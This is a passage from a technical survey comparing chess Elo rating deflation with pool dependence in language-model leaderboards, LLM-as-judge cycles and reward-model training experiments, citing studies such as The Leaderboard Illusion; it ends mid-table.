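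In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth (2011) used a chess program to measure quality of play independently of ratings. For each move in major tournaments since 1971, the program compared the position after the move with the position after the best available move. Among tournaments with the same average rating, the average error per move stayed roughly level over the decades. In tournaments with an average rating above 2650, it fell slightly after 1990, which suggests some rating deflation.

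Average error also depends on how difficult the positions are. Regan and colleagues therefore fitted a model that predicts how often a player of a given skill chooses each available move, based on how much worse it is than the best one. They used the model to estimate the error $e$ that players of each skill level would make on one common set of positions, and converted it to the Elo scale:

$$\text{intrinsic rating} = 3571 - 15413\,e.$$

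Here $e$ is measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is far ahead. An extra hundredth of a pawn per move lowers the intrinsic rating by 154 points. The researchers calibrated the formula on games from 2006 to 2009, then applied it to players who had the same official ratings in earlier periods.

| Official rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
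| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, earlier players would have higher intrinsic ratings than later players with the same official rating. Earlier players' intrinsic ratings were about 20 points higher at official ratings of 2500 and 2600, but 47 points lower at 2300 and 29 points lower at 2400. Because the differences go both ways and the last digit of these estimates isn't meaningful, the researchers concluded that there had been no overall inflation. They caution that intrinsic ratings may favor positional players over tactical ones, because the ratings don't measure how hard a player makes the game for the opponent.

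Sonas found that ratings had also become too spread out, mostly among lower-rated players. In the five years before the 2024 report, players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68 percent instead of the expected 76. Players rated about 1000 scored 19 percent against opponents rated about 1400, compared with an expected 8 percent.

A player's expected gain or loss therefore depended on which opponents they played. In *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, Sonas (2020) used results from 2017 to 2019 to calculate this effect for a typical player rated 1950 with a step size of 20. Over ten games, the player would lose about 15 points against opponents rated 1400 to 1699 but gain about 9 against opponents rated 2000 to 2299.

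Sonas attributes most of the problem to the ratings that new players receive. From 2010 to 2013, 46 percent of new ratings were between 1600 and 1899. Newcomers with low ratings tended to gain points in their first 15 games and those with high ratings tended to lose them, so the gains and losses roughly canceled. FIDE then lowered its rating floor, the lowest rating a player can have, to 1000 and made it easier to get a first rating. New ratings between 1000 and 1199 became the most common, and players who received them gained the most points once they played established players.

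Bartlomiej Macieja, a grandmaster and co-author of the 2011 study, objected that many low-rated players are juniors who are still improving, so they would beat expectations even if the rating system worked properly. In response, Sonas (2023), in an earlier report also titled *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, looked only at games between players aged 20 to 38, whose results had matched their ratings on average. In these games, players rated below 2000 should have scored about 25 percent against opponents from the next 200-point band up. They scored 34 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 117 points instead of nearly 200. Sonas concluded that the 1,000 points between 1000 and 2000 represented only about 600 points of playing strength.

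Some shortfall among favorites is unavoidable because ratings partly reflect luck. Players with high ratings are on average slightly overrated, and players with low ratings slightly underrated. Regan (2023), in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?*, estimates that this effect is about as large as the small shortfall that Sonas's proposed correction would have left in games from 2017 to 2019.

Game results also can't show whether ratings at the bottom of the list had fallen or ratings at the top had risen. Sonas's calculation assumed that players above 2000 were rated correctly and adjusted everyone else's ratings to match. This assumption plays the same role as the arbitrary zero point in a reward model.

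### Why the findings differ

The 2011 study's comparisons over time ran up to 2009 and covered players rated about 2200 or higher. Sonas's strongest evidence comes from later years and from players below 2000. Both findings can be right if deflation began among low-rated players and spread slowly to higher-rated ones.

Other studies of move quality support this explanation. ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* reports that the average error of players with the same rating changed little between 1993 and 2004. After FIDE lowered the rating floor to 1600, the error fell, and by 2019 a player was stronger than one with the same rating in 2000. In Regan's data from 2010 to 2019, the relationship between rating and move quality is nearly linear above 2000 but bends below it. Extending the straight part downward suggests that players rated 1000 should have been rated about 1335. This estimate, based on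 moves, is close to the 1400 that Sonas derived from game results.

Evidence from the number of masters is less clear. Regan and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the number of players rated at least 2203 and predicted that the number would level off at about 22,250. They did not need inflation to explain the growth. Sonas later found between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher on every January list from 2010 to 2024. He took this as a sign of deflation because the number of weaker players had grown enormously. A flat count fits either explanation, but the count fell every year after 2018, which is inconsistent with a growth curve that cannot fall.

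The pandemic then made many ratings out of date, because young players improved without playing rated games. In July 2023, Velpula Sarayu had a rating of 1845, but Regan's formula for such cases estimated her strength at 2398, and a more cautious version estimated it at 2224. Regan calculated that each master who played her ended up about 5 points lower than if her rating had been fair, whatever the result. He recommended redoing Sonas's analysis of 2021–2023 with corrected ratings, since those years mixed a temporary shock with the longer trend.

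### The 2024 adjustment and its results

On March 1, 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40 percent of its distance from 2000, so a rating of 1000 became 1400. The change affected about 350,000 players, as TarjeiJS reported in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*. FIDE also raised the rating floor to 1400. Sonas argued that changing the table of expected scores instead would not have worked, because ratings would have adjusted to the new table and ended up with the same problem.

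To slow future deflation, FIDE now calculates a new player's first rating as if the player had also drawn two games against opponents rated 1800. This pulls extreme first ratings toward the middle, much like a penalty on squared scores in a reward model. In Sonas's simulations, the changes together closed about two-thirds of the gap between favorites' expected and actual scores.

Regan's first checks after the adjustment gave mixed results. *CSE702 Week 2+*, a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, compares ratings with two measures of move quality, each of which should form a straight line when plotted against rating. From July to December 2024, the share of moves that matched the computer's first choice formed a straight line, but average error formed a curve, possibly because the adjustment had raised the lowest ratings too far. By January 2025, both lines were straight. Regan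 judged the correction to be "in good order", although, according to further notes from the university, this conclusion depends on one month of data. Some players also made errors large enough to imply a rating below 1400, so the new floor may be too high.

The average rating fell by about 1 point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, according to *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, on Ghita's blog vladchess. That doesn't prove that deflation continued, because about 3,500 new players joined each month, and if their ratings were below average, they would have lowered the average even if no one else's rating changed. Figures by age are a little more informative. In the first seven months, the average rose by 2 points among players young enough to be improving and fell by 3 among those in the stable age range, according to *FIDE rating changes* (vladchess, 2024). But players also entered and left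 these groups, which could have changed the averages too.

Differences between countries are much larger. In an article promoting a book on rating reform, Ghita analyzed nearly 200,000 games from 2025 between players from different national federations. Vietnamese players performed 101 points better than their ratings, and Swiss players performed 64 points worse. If both estimates are right, a Vietnamese player would score about 72 percent against a Swiss player with the same rating.

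These gaps can persist because more than 80 percent of rated games in 2025 were between players from the same federation. Such games show who is stronger within Vietnam or within Switzerland, but not how players from the two countries compare. The 2024 formula couldn't correct the gaps because it gave the same number of points to everyone with the same rating.

Top players could also still gain points by choosing weak opponents, because FIDE treated any rating gap above 400 points as if it were 400. In October 2025, FIDE dropped this rule for players rated above 2650. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes Sonas's estimate that an elite grandmaster who scores a typical 12.5 out of 13 against opponents rated below 2000 would gain 5 points under the old rule and lose 5 under the new one.

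### Testing the Bradley–Terry model on game results

Newcomers and outdated ratings can distort a pool even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct at every moment. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the model itself in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, using eight datasets covering chess, Go, Renju, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the card game Hearthstone, and votes between language models.

For most of the games, they split the results at random into two halves and fitted ratings to the first half. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the second half, with and without the players' first-half ratings as extra inputs. If the model is right, its ratings already contain all the useful information about the players, so the extra inputs should help no more than chance would allow, but they helped significantly. This version of the test didn't reject Bradley–Terry for Hearthstone or the language models,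 but a version designed to detect cyclic match-ups did. The weakest of the eight rejections had a p-value of about 0.001.

The tests show that the model is wrong, but not that the error is large, because 11.6 million chess games are enough to detect even a small departure from it. The main test also assumes that each player's strength is constant, so it can reject the model because players improved or declined, even if the model fits their games perfectly on any given day.

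### Transitive and cyclic parts

The Hodge decomposition splits a table of results into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part consists of differences between scores, with one score per player, and the cyclic part is everything those scores leave out. Hamilton and colleagues describe this split and credit its use for ratings to Balduzzi and colleagues (2018).

Suppose A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, B beats C at 3 to 1, and C beats A at 3 to 2. Each player's score is the average of their log-odds against everyone in the table, including 0 against themselves. A's score is (1.10 − 0.41 + 0)/3 = 0.23, B's is 0, and C's is −0.23. Subtracting the score differences from the actual log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

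| Match-up | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.46 | 0.87 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock–paper–scissors in which each player has a 70 percent chance of beating the next. It cancels out of every player's average, so it has no effect on the scores. Based on the transitive part alone, A would beat C 61 percent of the time, but A actually wins only 40 percent.

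A game can have a cyclic part even when its players don't beat each other in a cycle. In the Rock-or-Scissors game described earlier, the players have a clear ranking, but the cyclic part is still 0.17 for each pair.

The split also depends on which players are in the table, so the transitive part is not a measure of skill that holds in every pool. Adding an exact copy of C would put B ahead of A without changing any win rate, as in the earlier example of near-duplicate responses.

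Multidimensional ratings keep the cyclic information. As Tang and colleagues describe the method that Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, each player $i$ gets two lists of $k$ numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the predicted probability is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i\cdot v_j - u_j\cdot v_i).$$

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If $k$ is 1 and every $v$ equals 1, the formula reduces to $\sigma(u_i-u_j)$, the ordinary Elo prediction.

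A second pair of numbers per player can represent the cycle. Each pair is a point on a circle of radius 1, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − (−0.5) × 0 = 0.87. It gives the same value for B against C and for C against A, which matches the cyclic part in the table. With both pairs, the formula reproduces all three match-ups, but a player's strength now depends on the opponent, so the ratings no longer put everyone in a single order.

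### Why simple ratings can still predict well

Tang and colleagues compared how well several rating systems predicted each game from the games before it. The table shows the average loss for five of the datasets. A lower loss is better, and guessing 50 percent every time gives 0.693. TrueSkill, like Elo, gives each player one main rating, but also tracks how uncertain that rating is. The last column uses a separate estimated win rate for each pair of players.

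| Game | Elo | TrueSkill | Multidimensional | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| StarCraft | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Chess | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Go | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Hearthstone | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo outperformed multidimensional ratings on tennis, StarCraft, Renju and Scrabble, despite the evidence against Elo's model. It did not outperform them on chess or Go, where TrueSkill did better than both Elo and the multidimensional ratings.

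A rating system's total loss is its misfit, the loss that would remain even with the best possible ratings, plus the extra loss from learning those ratings from limited data. The tennis dataset has 190,230 matches among 7,245 players, who could form more than 26 million pairs, so most pairs never met. Elo has to learn only one number per player. For $N$ players and $T$ games, its average extra loss from learning is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$, even if the model is wrong and players' strengths change.

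More flexible systems start to outperform Elo when data are plentiful. In Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of card deck with over 4,600 games each, multidimensional ratings had the lowest loss. Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations, where Elo's advantage typically lasted while there were fewer than about 1,000 games per player. Plentiful data helped little with the language-model votes, where even the best multidimensional fit was barely better than the best single scores.

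Accurate predictions don't show that ratings are independent of the pool. These tests used games from the same matchmaking that produced the ratings, and in most of the datasets players tended to meet opponents of similar strength. An error in the rating gap between two players who never met would not have affected the results.

Tang and colleagues give an extreme example with five players who have a clear order of strength. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60 percent of games and does at least as well as player 3 against every other opponent. But the schedule includes only four pairings, in equal numbers: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 4 with 5, and 3 with 5. Player 2 wins 70 percent of games against player 4, player 4 is almost even with player 5, and player 3 wins 99 percent against player 5. With unlimited data, Elo rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2, even though it predicts the win rate for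 every scheduled pairing exactly. If every pair had met equally often, Elo would have ranked the players correctly.

### Limits of the comparison with reward models

Chess players improve and decline, so a change in the gap between two ratings may reflect a real change in skill. Pool dependence is easier to test in reward models, because a developer can have two models score exactly the same responses. Since the text of the responses is fixed, if the gap between two responses' scores differs from one model to the other, the cause must be the raters, the pool, the network or chance. However, few tasks have an independent measure of quality as good as a chess program. A math answer can be checked without relying on raters' opinions, but advice or a poem usually can't.

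Developers also normally train a reward model on a whole dataset, whereas chess ratings change game by game as points pass from loser to winner, so reward models have no direct counterpart to the losses that spread from underrated juniors to the rest of the chess pool. The rating differences between chess federations are a closer parallel, because raters may make many comparisons within each of two sets of responses and few between them.

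Chess ratings and reward model scores differ most in where they come from. A new chess player's first rating reflects a handful of results, and later games correct it. A reward model scores a new response from its text alone, and raters may never see that response, so an error can persist and affect every response with similar wording. But the model can also use shared features to relate responses that raters never compared, while the Elo system has no such features to relate players from federations that never meet.

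## What language-model leaderboards and automated judges show

Public leaderboards apply the Bradley–Terry model to whole language models rather than single responses. A language model's score is an average over the prompts people happen to send, so it can change with the prompts as well as the opponents, even if the language model stays the same. The pool of language models rarely stays fixed for long. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new entries on three consecutive days in October 2026.

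### How Arena computes its scores

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known of these leaderboards. A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous responses and votes for one or for a tie. Arena originally used Elo updates but now fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that scores fitted to all the votes converge to the true values, if true values exist, but scores updated one vote at a time never do.

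Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the fit in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. A vote for one model counts as two wins, and a tie counts as one win for each side. Arena anchors its scores by giving Mixtral 8x7B Instruct a score of 1,114. A model 200 points higher, at 1,314, should beat Mixtral about 76 percent of the time.

This anchor keeps the scores from all drifting up or down together, but the gaps between models can still change. If new votes lowered Mixtral's fitted strength by 10 points relative to every other model, Mixtral's score would stay at 1,114 and all the others would rise by 10 points.

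Arena also decides how often each model appears. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models typically have equal chances of selection, but new and leading ones may appear more often. Arena says there that reweighting the votes keeps the scores "unbiased" regardless of the selection probabilities. In a post about its ranking software, LMArena describes the reweighting as a way to treat models with fewer votes fairly.

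Reweighting can correct for uneven comparison frequencies. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, giving extra weight to the rarely compared pair A–B would produce the same scores as comparing every pair equally often. But reweighting can't make up for a pair with no votes, and it doesn't determine which models or prompts belong in the pool. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the scores can be unbiased only relative to a chosen pool.

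### Retired models and changing prompts

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 public models on Arena, using records of about 2 million votes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, which they disclose. The team found that Arena had almost stopped collecting votes on 205 models without announcing it, while its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena retired 88 percent of open-weight models, 89 percent of fully open-source ones and 80 percent of proprietary ones. It now keeps a public list of retired models.

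Retiring language models does little harm if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the questions stay the same, because old results then remain valid. But Arena's questions changed. Singh and colleagues report that the share of English prompts fell from over 80 percent to nearly 50 percent between April 2023 and January 2025. Their figures for the first and last months show a smaller shift, with non-English prompts rising from 23.9 to 43.5 percent. Russian prompts rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024.

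The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task to see how this could affect the ranking. Model B, for example, beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. Most of the first 1,000 comparisons used the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 shifted toward the second. When D was retired halfway through, the final ranking was completely different from the one produced when all four models were kept.

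A simpler case shows why. Suppose language models A and D are equally good at everything, and B beats each of them 90 percent of the time on one kind of question and 20 percent on another. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for each kind of question. If all three language models answer both kinds equally often, B wins 55 percent of its comparisons and scores 35 Elo points above the other two.

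Now suppose users ask only the first kind of question until D is retired, and only the second kind afterwards. Each remaining pair gets as many votes in the second period as in the first. D never gets the chance to beat B on the second kind of question, so the fit puts A 106 points above D, although they are equally good. B's lead over A also rises from 35 points to 88, even though A and B have answered the same questions as before, because no later losses to D offset B's early wins.

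The simulation by Singh and colleagues shows that retiring models can reorder those that remain. It doesn't show how much this has happened on Arena, because the researchers chose the win rates themselves. They treat the ranking without retirement as the true one, but that ranking also depends on how many questions of each kind users asked.

A second simulation tested the effect of connectivity, using seven models with fixed true ratings from 1000 to 1450. The fit recovered the true order from 2,000 comparisons spread over all pairs, but it misplaced four of the seven models when the same number of comparisons was restricted to a few pairs. Because the simulated results followed the Bradley–Terry model, these errors came from weak connectivity rather than misfit. The researchers warn that retiring many models could split Arena's pool in this way, but they don't show that it has.

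### The operators' reply and two identical models

LMArena, Arena's operator, disputed several of the audit's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that one calculation greatly undercounted open models by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Its main statistical objection concerned private testing, in which a developer tries several unreleased versions and publishes only the best.

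Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage of choosing the highest of several scores. They put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, and that any advantage soon disappears as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports that the operators simulated 50 identical submissions and found an effect about a tenth as large. This dispute is about picking a lucky score, which is a separate problem from retirement.

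The audit also included a real test, in which Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the intervals overlap. By a rough calculation, the scores of two identical models with these margins would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

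The difference is therefore sampling noise. The researchers' point was that a developer who could publish only the higher score would still benefit from it. The same noise matters when judging pool effects, because with this many votes, a gap of less than about 30 points between two scores could easily be chance.

### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough for GPT-4-1106-preview to replace GPT-4-0125-preview in first place. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

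| Comparisons | Total | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, automated judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

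These results mostly concern close contests. If a model has 5,000 votes against roughly equal opponents, removing one loss to an opponent it should beat 95 percent of the time raises its score by only about 0.13 Elo points. Removing two such votes can change which model ranks first only if the top two are almost tied.

More votes would not necessarily raise the percentages in the table. For a given gap between models, doubling the votes roughly doubles the number someone would have to remove to change the ranking, so the share stays about the same. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions. But it also had only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

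Confidence intervals are a better guide to such near-ties than ranks. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given every model's confidence interval, and treats models with overlapping ranges as tied. But Huang and colleagues found that even in rankings based on confidence intervals, removing a small share of the votes could make a model lose its sole lead.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also considered adding votes and reversing them. On the Arena dataset, their method changed first place by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. (Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two, so five is not the minimum.)

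They then set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighboring models had to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals did not overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two.

These changes all target the most influential votes. When the researchers changed 30 votes at random, the overall ranking hardly moved. A handful of votes can therefore matter a lot to someone trying to manipulate a leaderboard, but losing a few at random does not seriously threaten the overall ranking.

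### Removing a whole model

In one experiment from the same study, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the pool of models by removing the most influential one from each dataset, along with all its comparisons. In the Arena dataset, which has 64 models, this removed 6.2 percent of the votes, and 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one by 10 places.

The ranking stayed mostly the same. The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair. τ fell by 0.03, so only about 29 of the 1,953 remaining pairs switched order. In MT-Bench, no model changed rank even after 30 percent of the comparisons were removed.

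Removing a model can shift the others' scores through misfit, because each loses an opponent it may have done unusually well or badly against. But removal also leaves less data and weaker links between the remaining models, which would change the scores somewhat even if the Bradley–Terry model were true. The researchers found that the best predictor of how far the ranking changed was how well connected the removed model was. To isolate misfit, an experiment would also have to remove the same number of votes without removing a model, and check that connectivity was about the same.

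Other evidence suggests that misfit on Arena is small. As described earlier, Xing estimated a typical discrepancy of about 15 Elo points per pair. That is enough to reorder models with nearly equal scores, but not to move a weak model to the top.

### Cycles in automated judges

Many evaluations replace human voters with an automated judge, a language model that compares two responses. A judge can compare every pair of responses to the same prompt, so researchers can look for cycles directly. This is nearly impossible when each response appears in only one comparison.

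Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this for 20 language models, using AlpacaEval's instructions and with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Because judges often favor a response for its position, the researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged its preferences. For four sets of three models, they counted how often a judge's preferences among the three responses to an instruction were non-transitive.

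GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' responses formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions. The rate was highest when the three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 20.9 to 22.9 percent of instructions. This was not much more consistent than choosing at random, which would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. On over 96 percent of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference between at least two of the responses depended on the order in which they were presented.

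Position bias does not explain all the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo still produced some on instructions where its preferences stayed the same in both orders. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Both judges are old by current standards, so newer ones may have different rates.

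Cycle rates also depend heavily on how they are defined. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 68 percent for a newer judge, Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses that belong to any group linked by a chain of preferences or ties leading back to its start, excluding groups in which every pair is tied. If the judge reverses its choice when the two responses are shown in the opposite order, that counts as a tie. So if A beats B but C ties with both, all three responses are included in the rate.

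Yu and colleagues used this measure to filter training data for a smaller judge, removing the comparisons that conflicted with a consistent order, about a fifth of the total. The trained judge's rate fell from 64.3 to 50.5 percent, but its agreement with human raters improved by only 0.6 percentage points.

### The choice of baseline model

Averaging over many instructions hides most cycles. In the study by Xu and colleagues, which used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle in overall win rates. The win rates still didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the 20 models, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, but it won 72 percent.

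This small discrepancy matters because AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rates against a single baseline. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo would be 33 Elo points ahead of GPT-4o, although the two are evenly matched when compared directly. Each baseline gives a different star-shaped pool, and the spanning-tree proof showed that such pools can produce different scores.

The researchers ranked the models 20 times, using each one in turn as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models had the same rank every time. On average, 61 percent kept the same rank between any two baselines. These figures count a move of even one place as a change, so they are better evidence that the baseline affects the ranking than of how large the effect is.

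As an alternative, Xu and colleagues compared every pair of models in a round-robin tournament and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. Kendall's τ with Arena's ranking by human votes was 0.821 for AlpacaEval and 0.863 for the round robin, both after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The 20 models form 190 pairs, so AlpacaEval ordered 17 pairs differently from Arena, and the round robin ordered 13 differently.

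Without the length correction, the round robin reduced the number from 35 to 30. The correction therefore helped far more than the extra comparisons. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from Arena, because human votes have their own biases.

A full round robin takes many comparisons because each new model has to face all the others. The researchers also tested a method that chooses each opponent to narrow down where the new model ranks. It needs about five opponents for a leaderboard of 20 models, and its rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as the round robin's did.

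A round robin removes the dependence on one baseline, but the scores can still depend on which models take part.

### Showing a judge a third response

In the examples so far, the preference between two models or responses stayed the same while the pool changed. But a judge's preference can change with what else it reads at the same time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama 3 models to rank three responses, A, B and C. They then replaced C with another response, D, and checked whether the order of A and B reversed.

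When the third response came last, replacing it reversed the order of A and B in 7.1 percent of cases for the 70-billion-parameter judge and 10.5 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. When it came first, the rates rose to 13.5 and 17.0 percent. Some of these reversals probably occurred because A and B were so nearly tied that any change to the text could reverse them, since the position of the third response should not matter to a judge that only compares A with B.

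Reweighting the comparisons cannot undo such an effect, because the preference itself has changed. Showing the judge only two responses at a time avoids the effect. Rankings of three or more responses may already contain it, even if a developer later splits them into pairs.

A judge can also rate each response alone. On MT-Bench, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response of each pair to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without changing its content. The judges then switched their preference to the rewritten response in about 35 percent of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9 percent of cases when they rated each response separately.

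Ratings given to each response separately don't directly depend on the other responses, but they can miss small differences in quality, and raters may use the scale differently. Pairwise comparison is better suited to detecting small differences, but it can also magnify irrelevant ones.

### Redundant prompts

The mix of prompts can also influence which models developers build. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who always try to raise their Elo ratings. Each simulated model has a list $m$ of its abilities in several skills, and each prompt has a list $p$ of how much it draws on each skill. The advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ on a prompt is

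$$p\cdot(m_i-m_j).$$

Averaged over all prompts, improving a skill raises a model's rating in proportion to how much the prompts use that skill. If coding makes up 50 percent of the demand, math 30 percent and writing 20 percent, a one-unit improvement in coding raises the rating by 0.5, compared with 0.2 for writing. The gain from coding stays the same however good the model already is at it, so a developer who wants the highest rating would always work on coding.

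In the simulation, each new model was chosen to get the highest rating, and the models gradually specialized in whichever skills the initial prompts happened to emphasize. Letting users add prompts made this worse, because the simulation favored prompts that best separated the existing models, and these tended to test the skills in which the models already differed most.

In about 197,000 real conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated an average of 20 percent of the prompts. Arena removes duplicates from the data it releases, but that doesn't correct for having too many different questions about the same skill.

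The same researchers tested how much a developer can gain by training for Arena's mix of questions. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on questions taken from Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. The gain was specific to Arena's kind of question, as the simulation would suggest. But one training experiment can't show that whole companies have specialized in this way.

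Liu and colleagues propose treating evaluation as a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king and the rebel each win if their model gives the better response, but the rebel is penalized for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player scores higher when the two responses differ more in quality.

At an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A model's rating is how much the king's average payoff would change if the king always chose that model. Extra copies of a prompt give the prompt player no new options, so they need not affect the ratings.

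But a game can have several equilibria, and the usual method of choosing among them would again let copies affect the result. It starts by spreading probability evenly over all options, so a prompt that appears nine times would start with 90 percent and one that appears once with 10 percent. The researchers instead start by treating identical options as one, which gives each of the two prompts 50 percent.

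One study compared Elo and equilibrium rankings of 17 language models on 500 prompts from Arena, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The two rankings were similar when the prompts contained no duplicates. Adding 250 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly moved it well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500 copies.

Gemini was judging its own responses, so the researchers warn against reading the ranking as an objective comparison of the models. The robustness test is more convincing because adding copies changed only the prompts, not the judge. The guarantee does not apply to near-copies, although the ranking changed only gradually in the researchers' tests.

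Like the lotteries described earlier, equilibrium ratings can still change when someone adds a genuinely new model or prompt. They also don't depend on how often people ask each question, which is an advantage if the repetition is accidental or malicious. But if half of users want help with coding, a developer may have good reason to make coding half of the score.

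## Experiments that change what a reward model is trained on

A developer can retrain a reward model on different comparisons and score the same responses with both versions, whereas nobody can rerun a leaderboard's history with different opponents. Several studies have changed the training comparisons, but most also changed something else.

### What a clean test needs

In a clean test, researchers train two reward models on comparisons that differ only in which responses they include or how those responses are paired. The raters, prompts, number of comparisons and network architecture stay the same. Both models then score the same set of responses, and the researchers check whether the gaps between the responses' scores differ between the two models.

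An experiment that changes the pool of compared responses has to keep the architecture fixed, because the architecture also affects which responses a reward model judges well. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. One scores a single response at a time, and the other compares two responses and selects the better one. The first was more accurate on held-out pairs from the training source, while the second was more accurate on RewardBench, whose pairs came from elsewhere.

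A clean test also needs repeated training runs on the same pool as a control. In *Poolwise*, when reward models were trained twice with the same settings, the two runs ordered 15 to 19 percent of same-prompt response pairs differently. If reward models trained on different pools disagree about 17 percent of pairs, the pool may have had no effect.

Matched runs can still reveal small effects. The same study trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model with the same starting network, training pairs, number of updates and five random seeds. In one version, training also pulled each prompt's average score toward the average rating of its responses. In another, it pulled the average toward a different prompt's rating. These two versions ranked 16 percent of same-prompt pairs differently, no more than retraining alone would produce. But when each version picked the top 30 percent of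 responses across all prompts, the version trained with the correct averages picked responses that raters had scored 0.078 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. It did better with all five seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Four datasets and one test set

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* reports an experiment on real preference data. The researchers trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. Each model was a single linear layer on top of the same frozen Llama 3.1 8B network. They tested all four on the same set of UltraFeedback pairs, using another reward model to decide which response in each pair was better.

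| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
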